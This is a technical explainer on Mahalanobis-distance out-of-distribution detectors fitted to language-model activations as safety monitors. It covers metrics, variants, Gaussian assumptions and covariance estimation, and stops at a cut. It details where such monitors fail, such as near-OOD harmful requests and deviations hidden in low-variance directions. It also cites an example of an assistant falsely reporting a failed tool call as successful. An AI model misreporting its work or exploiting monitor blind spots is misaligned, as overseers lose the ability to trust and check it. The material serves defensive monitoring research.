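# Gaussian Out-of-Distribution Detection on Language Model Activations as a Safeguard Against Unusual Inputs

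## What the detector reads and how its performance is measured

Gaussian out-of-distribution detection flags inputs to a language model that look unlike the inputs its operator expects. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. The operator runs a large set of harmless inputs through the model, records these numbers and fits a multivariate Gaussian to them. This is the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and it describes the centre of the harmless inputs and how far they usually spread from it in each direction. If a new input's numbers are far from the centre relative to that spread, the input counts as unusual, and the system can block it or pass it to a person. The method is attractive because it needs no examples of harmful inputs, but this also causes most of its problems, since many unusual inputs are harmless.

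### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and in English one token covers just under four characters on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately.

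Neither part overwrites what was there before. Both add to it, so for any one token:

vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

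An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representations" and "activations" interchangeably, and other papers write "embedding" or "hidden state". The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Qwen3-8B has the same width and 36 layers (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 2025), while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 8,192 numbers per activation. A prompt of 100 tokens, roughly 400 characters of English, produces 3,200 activations in the smaller Llama model, or about 13 million numbers. A simple detector uses only one of those 3,200 vectors.

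That one vector very often belongs to the last token. In these models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire input (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

There is no reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to represent danger. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the weights that connect to it, without changing the model's behavior. The individual coordinates are in that sense arbitrary, so a detector has to use the pattern across all of them.

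### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A distribution, loosely, is a source of inputs together with how often each kind turns up. The reference set is the harmless inputs that an operator uses to fit the detector. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the reference set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the detection task in much this way and leaves the choice of distribution to each application. The term OOD therefore has a definite meaning only relative to a reference set. For example, a Python script is OOD for a detector fitted on questions about tax returns but in-distribution for one fitted on a coding assistant's traffic.

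The same applies to tests of language models, whose training text usually includes nearly everything. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark of unforeseen failures by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset that excluded certain failures. The test conversations are OOD relative to the safe and unsafe examples used to train the monitors but, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, not relative to the text used to pretrain the underlying models.

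Some departures from the reference set are much easier to detect than others. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses "near-OOD" for data that differ from the reference set only in meaning and "far-OOD" for data that also show an obvious change of domain or style. For a detector fitted on English chat, a message in Swahili is far-OOD even if it asks for a soup recipe. Feng and colleagues tested harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, and a monitor that included a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them. A near-OOD example is a user asking how to reset the password on an ex-partner's laptop, when the reference set contains many people asking how to reset the password on their own. These requests have the same language, topic and tone, and nearly all the same words.

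Image researchers measured the gap some years ago. Several methods distinguished photographs of house numbers from a reference set of 100 everyday object classes almost perfectly, scoring close to 99% on the AUROC scale explained below. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the best method reached only around 85% on ten other object classes, which were much closer in meaning to the reference set. This is awkward for a safeguard, because a harmful request in plain English is harder to detect as unusual than a harmless one in an unexpected language.

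### Resemblance to known harm, or to known harmless use

The usual automatic safeguard is a safety classifier, which many papers call a guard model. Developers train it on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, and it returns roughly the probability that a new input belongs with the unsafe examples. A one-class detector is trained only on harmless examples, and its score rises as an input departs from them in any direction. Feng and colleagues summarize the classifier's question as "is this safe?" and the detector's as "is this something I've seen before?"

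The argument for a one-class detector is that a classifier can learn only from harms that somebody has already found, collected and labelled. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which the unsafe inputs a deployed model receives can come to differ from the labelled ones: new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training), harmful behaviours missing from the training set, and subject areas new to the model. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attacker needs to find only one form of prompt outside the classifier's training data, while the defender has to keep adding to that data. A one-class detector instead models harmless use, which seems likely to change less.

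Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can call external software functions. In the training data, these calls always succeed and are labeled safe. Later a call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The classifier has in effect learned that function calls are safe, so it misses the lie. The OOD detector should flag the error message because nothing like it appeared in the training data. The example makes the method look more effective than it was on the benchmark. In conversations of roughly this kind, the classifier alone caught 0.6%, and the classifier with a Mahalanobis detector caught 2.7%.

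Ganguly and colleagues go further and argue that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, since they must depart from natural language to work. That is believable for a prompt full of encoded text or strange role-play, but much less so for the one about the ex-partner's laptop. The detector measures only how far an input is from the data its operator collected, not whether it is harmful, so harmless inputs of a kind the reference set barely covers may also score high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

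### From harmless inputs to a decision

The operator first collects harmless inputs. Ganguly and colleagues drew about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions for a detector that is related to the Gaussian one but works on the output of separate text-encoding models. Chen and colleagues pooled around 206,000 examples for each model they studied. The range of inputs matters at least as much as the number, because leaving out a legitimate use leads to false alarms later.

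The next step is to run each input through the language model and save the activation at a chosen layer and token. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 40,000 inputs, this produces a table with 40,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Fitting the detector means computing the mean of each column and the covariance matrix, a 4,096-by-4,096 table of how much each column varies and how each pair of columns varies together. The detector then scores each new input by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean in units of the reference set's spread in each direction.

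The detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator scores harmless inputs that were not used in the fit and chooses a value that only a small share of them exceed. These inputs must be new because the mean and covariance were fitted to the reference set, so its members score lower than new harmless inputs would. A threshold taken from the reference set would therefore produce more false alarms than intended. Neither the fit nor the threshold uses harmful examples. Feng and colleagues chose a share of 1% and had 2,160 held-out safe conversations, so their exact threshold depended on the 22 or so highest-scoring ones.

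Policy determines whether the system blocks the response to a flagged input, has the assistant refuse, or sends the conversation to the developer for review. A false alarm sent to review takes a few minutes of somebody's time, while one that blocks the response denies a user an answer they were entitled to. Review also allows a correction that blocking alone does not. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless flagged inputs to the reference data so that the detector no longer treats them as unusual.

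### Three ways to report performance

Suppose a detector scores 100 harmless and 20 harmful inputs. The scores below are invented, with higher meaning more unusual.

| Score | Harmless inputs | Harmful inputs |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 to 90 | 0 | 2 |
| 70 to 80 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 to 70 | 0 | 17 |
| 50 to 60 | 45 | 0 |
| 40 to 50 | 0 | 1 |
| below 40 | 50 | 0 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. With 20 harmful and 100 harmless inputs, there are 2,000 pairs to compare. The two highest-scoring harmful inputs each outscore 99 harmless ones, the next seventeen each outscore 95, and the last outscores 50. That puts 198 + 1,615 + 50 = 1,863 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 1,863 / 2,000,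 or about 0.93.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. To measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, the operator first decides how many false alarms are tolerable and sets the threshold accordingly. At a false positive rate of 1%, only one of the 100 harmless inputs may exceed the threshold, which puts the threshold at 80. Two of the 20 harmful inputs score above 80, so recall is only 10%, even though the detector's AUROC is 0.93.

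The false positive rate at 95% recall instead fixes the share of harmful inputs that the operator requires the detector to catch, and measures the share of harmless inputs flagged as a result. Catching 19 of the 20 harmful inputs requires lowering the threshold to 60. Five harmless inputs then trigger the detector, which is a false positive rate of 5%.

So the same detector catches a tenth of harmful requests if the operator tolerates false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, and nearly all of them if the operator tolerates 5%. This difference doesn't show up in AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. A few high-scoring harmless inputs barely change AUROC, even when they determine where the threshold must go. For example, if a service received a million requests a day and 1,000 were harmful, the detector would catch 100 of them at the strict threshold,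 with about 10,000 false alarms, and 950 at the loose one, with about 50,000.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ widely in recall at a low false positive rate. Chen and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector to activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and measured an AUROC of 0.913 and a recall of 40.9% at a 5% false positive rate. On Google's Gemma 4 26B, the same kind of detector had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.901, but a higher recall, 64.1%. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations that, unlike the Mahalanobis detector, learns from labelled harmful examples. On the Llama model, the probe's AUROC was 0.972, modestly higher than the Mahalanobis detector's, but its recall was 90.5%, more than double.

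In older results, "false positive rate at 95%" can mean either the share of harmless inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, which is how Ganguly and colleagues use it, or the share of outliers missed when it accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reports both, and for one simple baseline they are 31.7% and 43.9% on the same data.

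### Where the method comes from

P. C. Mahalanobis defined the distance now named after him in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied it to deep image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They fitted one Gaussian per image class, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scored each new image by its distance to the nearest class. In one test, their method caught 90.9% of the outliers while accepting 95% of ordinary images, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. Xu, He and colleagues then applied the distance to text in *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*, to detect requests that fit none of a dialogue system's categories. In a wider comparison on three datasets, Podolskiy and colleagues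 found that the Mahalanobis distance on transformer representations beat the alternatives. Mislabelled examples caused the worst errors on one of those datasets, but some of the other errors there were near-OOD confusions. For example, a system that could only send text messages also accepted a request to read out a friend's message. In 2022 the distance was applied to harmful requests to a chat assistant, with ordinary helpful requests as the reference set.

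## The Gaussian fit and the Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the reference set contains N harmless inputs with activations x₁, …, x_N, each a column of d numbers. The mean and the covariance matrix are

μ = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N

Σ = [(x₁ − μ)(x₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (x_N − μ)(x_N − μ)ᵀ] / N

The raised T turns a column into a row, so each product in the second formula is a d-by-d table with every pair of coordinates multiplied together. After averaging, the variances lie on the diagonal of Σ and the covariances everywhere else. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

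D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. With only one coordinate, this would be (x − μ)² divided by the variance, which is the squared number of standard deviations between x and the mean. Detectors usually skip the square root, since taking it would not change which inputs score higher. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied these same formulas in the chat-assistant study mentioned earlier.

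The distance is closely tied to the Gaussian density. The logarithm of that density is

log p(x) = −½ D²(x) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π

Once the operator has fitted the detector, only the first term depends on x, so the larger an input's distance, the lower the density the fitted Gaussian gives it. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, used this identity to measure how improbable each word's activation is at every layer of three language models.

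### Why nearly constant directions get the most weight

The formula is easier to read in a different set of coordinates. Every covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the reference set's variation is uncorrelated. Call them v₁, …, v_d, each of length 1, and call the variances along them λ₁, …, λ_d (the eigenvalues). The inverse matrix has the same eigenvectors, with variances 1/λ₁, …, 1/λ_d in place of the originals. If lᵢ = vᵢᵀ(x − μ) is how far x lies from the mean along direction i, then

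D²(x) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

Each term in the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations between the activation and the mean along one direction. Dividing by the variance makes a deviation of a given size add most to the distance in directions where harmless inputs vary least.

If harmless activations have a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 0.25 along two uncorrelated directions, the point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has 2.25/0.25 = 9. The second point is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its score is four times as high because harmless inputs vary much less in that direction. It is three standard deviations from the mean, while the first point is only 1.5.

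Because the directions come from the data, rotating the whole space leaves every score unchanged. That suits activations, whose individual coordinates are largely arbitrary. It also means the detector depends on the covariances as well as the variances. Li tested this with the language model RoBERTa on pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one with a linguistic error, and counted how often the faulty sentence had the lower density. It did in 83.0% of pairs with the full covariance matrix, 75.5% with only the diagonal, and 75.2% with the same variance in every direction.

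The heavy weight on quiet directions has a cost, since the smallest variances are also the hardest to estimate from limited data.

### What scores to expect

For exactly Gaussian data, each of the d terms is the square of a standard normal variable, with mean 1 and variance 2. The terms are independent, so their sum, the squared distance, follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90. About 95% of harmless inputs would score between 3,920 and 4,270.

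The Mahalanobis distance of a typical input is about 64, give or take 0.7. Typical inputs therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, and almost none lie near the mean itself. Although a Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, an activation near that point would have to be close to average in all 4,096 directions at once, which almost never happens. An input exactly at the mean would have a squared distance of 0, about 45 standard deviations below the usual value. A detector that flags only high scores would rank this extremely unusual input as the most ordinary one possible.

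The plain distance is better at detecting small deviations spread over many directions than a large one confined to a few. If the data were exactly Gaussian, a threshold of about 4,310 would flag 1% of harmless inputs. If an input is typical in every direction except one, where it is five standard deviations out, that direction contributes 25 to the score instead of the usual 1 or so. The extra 24 points are only about a quarter of the score's standard deviation on harmless inputs, so the input will probably pass. It would have to be nearly 15 standard deviations out in that direction to push an otherwise average score over the threshold. A group of inputs with just 10% more variance than harmless ones in every direction would average about 4,506, and the detector would flag about 98% of them.

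### Variants and what they correct

The nearest-class score of Lee and colleagues uses a mean μₖ for each class and computes Σ from the deviations of all images from their own class mean:

score(x) = the smallest value, over all classes k, of (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

Measuring distance from the nearest class mean corrects an error that arises when a single Gaussian is fitted to harmless inputs that form separate groups. Suppose that, along one direction, half the harmless inputs cluster around −10 and half around +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 101, so a point at 0, in the empty gap between the groups, gets the lowest possible score. Measured from the nearest class mean, the same point scores 100.

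*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the same construction to a safety classifier. It computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, again with a shared covariance matrix, and flags a new prompt if it is far from both means. This method needs labelled unsafe examples, so it is no longer a one-class detector. A high score means that the prompt resembles neither the safe prompts nor the unsafe ones.

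*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) studied the problem of having few informative directions among many uninformative ones, using the near-OOD image test described earlier. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the unusual images deviated clearly more than the ordinary ones. Both deviated about equally in the remaining directions, which contributed a large part of the total distance and made the difference harder to detect. The total distance had an AUROC of 0.75.

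Their relative distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole reference set without class labels:

relative distance to class k = D²ₖ(x) − D²₀(x)

Apart from constants, this is a likelihood ratio that compares how well the input fits a particular class with how well it fits the reference set as a whole. In a direction that does not distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians are almost the same, so their terms cancel. The AUROC rose to 0.81. In a simulation where only one direction carried any signal, it rose from 0.83 to 1.

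The gain from the relative distance depends on how much irrelevant variation the activations contain. Ren and colleagues also used BERT, an early language model, to detect requests outside a dialogue system's categories. When BERT had no further training, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After they trained BERT to recognise the categories, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They suspect this training removed most of the uninformative features.

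The relative distance needs classes. With only one, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are identical, and every input scores zero. Bai and colleagues faced this difficulty because helpful requests to an assistant do not fall into natural classes. Their simplified relative distance subtracts a distance that ignores correlations:

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

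Here Σ_diag is Σ with every off-diagonal entry set to zero. For example, two coordinates might each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together in harmless inputs. The point (1, −1) breaks this pattern. Its full distance is 20 and its diagonal distance is 2, so its score is 18. The point (1, 1) follows the pattern, and its score is about 1.05 − 2 = −0.95. Each coordinate is one standard deviation from its mean at both points, so the scores differ only because of how the coordinates are combined.

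On harmful prompts, this version beat the plain distance at every layer and model size that Bai and colleagues tried. However, an input can score as more ordinary the further it lies from the mean in a direction that harmless inputs share. In the example, the point (3, 3) scores about 9.5 − 18 = −8.5, lower than (1, 1) and lower than the mean, which scores 0. The score also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the example by 45 degrees makes the two coordinates uncorrelated, and every point then scores zero. The method must therefore rely on something about the particular coordinates a trained model uses, although in theory those are arbitrary.

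A fourth variant, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), keeps only the direction of each activation. It divides each vector by its length, both before fitting the mean and covariance and before scoring a new input. Müller and Hein had noticed that in some image models the score depended mostly on length, with longer vectors scoring higher whether or not the image was unusual. Single-colour images often produce short vectors, so detectors accepted them even though they look nothing like photographs.

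Across 44 vision models, normalising the length reduced the average share of unusual images that the detector missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images. It helped all but three models. In one of those three, the share missed rose from 25.7% to 28.3%, and the lengths had already been close to what a Gaussian would produce.

Finally, one can replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of several, each with its own mean, covariance matrix and share of the data. In principle, this handles distinct groups of harmless inputs without needing labels for them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that the determinant term in the log-density then differs between Gaussians, so the detector has to use the full density instead of the distance alone. Each additional Gaussian also makes the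 estimation problem worse, because it needs its own covariance matrix.

There is little evidence that mixtures work better than a single Gaussian. On the sentence pairs described above, Li measured 83.0% accuracy with one Gaussian, 84.9% with eight and 82.7% with sixteen, and judged the gain too small to justify the extra training time. But Li's reference set was 1,000 sentences of general English, and an assistant's traffic might contain more distinct groups. Müller and Hein say that attempts to use mixtures on large image collections without changing how the model is trained have so far failed.

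### Whether activations are Gaussian

An operator who uses the detector only to rank inputs does not need harmless activations to be exactly Gaussian. If their density falls steadily across nested ellipsoids around the mean, a larger distance always means a lower density, even if the tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, accordingly lists the method's main weaknesses as its sensitivity to the covariance estimate and its assumption of a roughly elliptical shape.

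A threshold taken from the chi-squared distribution relies on the Gaussian assumption far more than the ranking of inputs does, because it depends on exactly how the scores are spread. Suppose the activations are Gaussian except that each input's deviation from the mean is also multiplied by a random factor, usually within about 5% of 1. The ranking is still correct, but the squared distances have a standard deviation of about 420 instead of the predicted 90, and the threshold of 4,310 flags roughly 30% of harmless inputs instead of the intended 1%. Setting the threshold on held-out harmless inputs avoids this error.

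Real image models show this variation. Müller and Hein drew artificial vectors from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of real vectors. The artificial vectors barely varied in length, as the theory predicts, but the lengths of the real vectors had heavy tails in the models where the detector did badly. One such model classified images more accurately than a model whose lengths looked Gaussian (87.1% against 84.5%), but its detector missed 58.2% of unusual images, compared with 31.3% for the other model.

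For language models, *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that the activations entering the feed-forward part of each layer have a single peak and are approximately Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. This supports a Gaussian fit but does not establish it, because each coordinate can be Gaussian without the coordinates together forming a multivariate Gaussian. A more direct check compares the squared Mahalanobis distances of harmless inputs with the chi-squared distribution they would follow if the activations were Gaussian. *QAEncoder* (2024) does this for text representations with 768 dimensions. It also reports that a standard test often rejected samples that were Gaussian, unless the sample was very large relative to the number of dimensions.

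*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a few outlier coordinates whose values are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at one token position, and nearly the same for all inputs. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), such outliers occupy fixed coordinates and occur on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. They persist through the middle layers and shrink near the final layer.

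A coordinate that is always huge does no harm, because the mean accounts for its size and the covariance matrix accounts for its scale. A coordinate that is only sometimes huge can distort the score. Suppose a coordinate is about 1,000 in 1% of harmless inputs and close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1, in the rest. Its overall variance is then about 9,900. The rare harmless inputs gain about 99 points from this coordinate, which is more than one standard deviation of the total score. A new input with a value of 50, which is far outside the range of the other 99%, gains only about 0.16 points. A coordinate could behave this way if the detector reads the last token and only some prompts end in a full stop. Length normalisation might make the problem worse, because one enormous coordinate accounts for nearly all of a vector's length, and dividing by that length would shrink every other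 coordinate.

Outlier activations vary widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance at those depths, whereas the other models needed hundreds. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder pattern in the models it tested, where the largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average and never more than 17%. It would make sense to check for outliers in the particular model, layer and token position before trusting the fit.

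When harmless use falls into separate groups, the ranking breaks down as well. A general assistant answers coding questions, recipe requests and letters of complaint, and these may form clusters with gaps between them. As in the example with clusters at −10 and +10, a single Gaussian can score an input in a gap as more typical than any real request. Setting the threshold on held-out data keeps the false positive rate at its intended level but doesn't correct the ranking. Class means or mixtures could correct it, if the operator can find sensible groups and has enough data for each.

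### Why the same score works on some models and fails on others

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) examines which properties of a model's representations make the Mahalanobis distance effective at detecting unusual inputs. The study covers only vision models. It used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the reference set and took unusual images from five other collections. Across twelve models, the plain distance missed between about 25% and 46% of unusual images while accepting 95% of ordinary ones. A model's accuracy at classifying images was a poor predictor of how well the detector worked on it.

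Models also differed in which directions were useful for detection. For some, a few high-variance directions were enough for near-best detection, while others needed most of the directions. In one model, the best results came mainly from low-variance directions, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues saw in their image classifier. A rule such as "keep only the top 120 directions" would therefore improve detection for one model and severely weaken it for another.

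To explain this, Janiak and colleagues split the squared distance into two factors:

D²(x) = ‖x − μ‖² × W(x)

The first factor is the ordinary squared distance from the mean. The second, called stretch, is an average of 1/λ₁, …, 1/λ_d, weighted by the share of the squared distance that lies in each direction. Two inputs equally far from the mean can therefore have very different scores if one deviates in low-variance directions and the other in high-variance directions. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.25, the stretch is 0.25 for the point (3, 0) and 4 for (0, 1.5). If harmless inputs vary widely in either factor, their scores spread out, and unusual inputs become harder to separate from them.

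Two measurements on ordinary images predicted much of the difference in detection performance between models. The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out within a small neighbourhood, estimated from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. The second is how steeply the variances within each class fall from the largest to the smallest. Detection tended to be better in models with a lower product of the two. Neither measurement requires unusual inputs, so an operator could in principle compare representations before seeing an attack.

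Janiak and colleagues also made length normalisation adjustable by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and a β of 1 gives Müller and Hein's full normalisation. The best value varied widely between models and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Choosing β using only ordinary images reduced the average share of missed images to 35.3%, from 37.2% with the plain distance and 36.0% with full normalisation.

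The improvement is small, and the explanation for it is incomplete. Across models, a lower product was associated with better detection, but when choosing β for a single model, the procedure usually picks the value that gives the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across models need not determine the best setting within one. The product is better seen as a useful correlate of good detection than as its cause.

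In a study of images, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured how tightly each class gathers around its mean and how the class means are arranged. These measurements correlated with which detectors ranked best (coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70). The researchers also used them to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a different model architecture without any unusual images.

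Sometimes the representation lacks the information needed to detect an unusual input. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers trained on a single kind of picture, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. Training suppressed the directions that did not help distinguish the classes, including many that would have revealed a completely different kind of picture. If ordinary and unusual inputs both have almost no variation in those directions, dividing by a small variance recovers little. Adding a constant to every variance, the usual way to keep the inverse stable, also limits how much the distance can amplify any remaining differences.

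A model trained on a broad range of images had the opposite weakness. It missed 81% of images from the same domain whose class was left out of the reference set, but only about 1% of images from other domains. Language models also train on very broad data, so detectors that use their activations may share this weakness.

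## Estimating the covariance from limited data

The formulas so far treat μ and Σ as known, but an operator has to estimate both from a sample of harmless inputs. The mean is easy to estimate. With 40,960 examples, each coordinate of the estimated mean is typically off by about 1/200 of that coordinate's standard deviation. The covariance matrix is much harder to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries in 4,096 dimensions, and the Mahalanobis distance uses its inverse, which depends most on the directions that a sample estimates worst. Below, S is the sample covariance matrix and Σ is the true one.

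### Too few examples, and barely enough

N examples vary around their mean in at most N − 1 directions, just as two points vary only along the line between them. With 3,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, at least 1,097 directions have zero sample variance. The sample covariance S then has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by those zeros. Software often substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions, so an input could deviate in any of them by any amount without changing its score.

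With slightly more examples than dimensions, S has an inverse, but the inverse is misleading. The smallest eigenvalue of S is the lowest sample variance in any direction, and with so many directions, the examples will happen to vary little in some of them. New inputs vary by the usual amount in those directions, so the detector divides their squared deviations by a variance that is far too small.

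For Gaussian data, the squared distance of a fresh harmless input is on average N/(N − d − 2) times its true value. The table gives examples in 4,096 dimensions with a true variance of 1 in every direction. The last column shows how far an otherwise average input must deviate in a single direction to exceed a threshold that flags 1% of fresh harmless inputs.

| Examples | Range of estimated variances | Average fresh score, relative to its true value | Deviation needed, in standard deviations |
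|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.009 to 3.6 | 5.5 times | about 23 |
| 40,960 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 1.1 times | about 15 |
| Σ known exactly | 1 | 1 | just under 15 |

Uneven errors across directions add noise to the scores. With 5,000 examples, an input has to be much more unusual to stand out from that noise. Multiplying every score by 5.5 would not by itself harm detection, because the threshold could rise by the same factor.

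The reference set shows no inflation because its own deviations went into S. If S has an inverse, the squared distances of the examples used to fit it average exactly 4,096, however few examples there are. With 5,000 examples, none of them can score above 4,999, while fresh harmless inputs average about 22,700. More data narrows the gap slowly. If an operator picks the threshold that 1% of the reference set exceeds, it would flag about 99% of fresh harmless inputs with 40,960 examples, and still about 13% with 165,000.

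If harmless examples are too scarce to hold some back for setting the threshold, the operator can leave out each example in turn, refit the Gaussian to the rest, and score the one left out. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) does this with 200 examples and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, explained below.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) measured the gap in simulations. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples, the detector could distinguish an input from fresh harmless data only if its distance exceeded 62, although the true distances of harmless inputs cluster around 45. With 20,000 examples, the limit fell to 50.

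They conclude that estimation error makes the method ineffective for near-OOD inputs, but this error explains only part of the difficulty. In one of their tests, the unusual inputs were shifted by 8 standard deviations, which is small compared with the random variation across 2,000 directions. Even with a perfectly known covariance, the AUROC would be only about 0.76. Estimating the covariance from 5,000 examples lowers the AUROC to about 0.71.

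The error matters far more when there are about as many examples as dimensions. With 2,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis AUROC in another of their simulations was about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an example with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 0.8 on the same data. With 20,000 examples, the two methods' AUROCs were much closer.

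All these calculations assume independent Gaussian examples. A reference set with many near-identical prompts, or many tokens from each prompt, contains less information than the same number of independent examples. The operator can check the estimate by comparing the average squared distance of held-out inputs with d. If the average is far above d, the operator needs more data or a more stable estimate.

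### Shrinkage toward a multiple of the identity

Linear shrinkage stabilises the inverse by mixing S with a much simpler matrix:

Σ_α = (1 − α) S + α (tr S / d) I

Here tr S is the sum of the variances, so tr S / d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. Shrinkage leaves the eigenvectors of S unchanged and moves every eigenvalue toward the average, raising the small ones and lowering the large ones. With any α above 0, the shrunk matrix has an inverse even when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

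Suppose three directions have sample variances 100, 1 and 0.01. Their average is 33.67, so with α = 0.1 each variance becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 3.367.

| | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample variance | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance after shrinkage | 93.4 | 4.27 | 3.38 |
| Weight in the distance before | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Weight in the distance after | 0.011 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

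Shrinkage reduces the weight on the third direction from 100 to 0.30, but the weight now hardly depends on the variance estimate. If the true variance there were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the unshrunk weight would be wrong by a factor of two, while the shrunk weight would change by less than 1%.

However, shrinkage makes the detector almost insensitive to deviations in the third direction. An input that lies 0.5 from the mean along this direction is five standard deviations out, which adds 25 to its score before shrinkage but only 0.07 after. Even α = 0.1 therefore removes most of the evidence if harmful inputs differ from harmless ones mainly in such low-variance directions. Shrinkage is useful when these directions contain only noise, because it removes most of that noise from the score.

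At α = 1, the estimate keeps only the average variance of S. The score is then the squared Euclidean distance from the mean divided by a constant, so it ranks inputs the same way Euclidean distance does. The choice of α therefore also determines how much the detector uses the shape of the harmless data.

### How to choose α

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A Well-Conditioned Estimator for Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, derived the α that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix, summed over all its entries. In simplified form,

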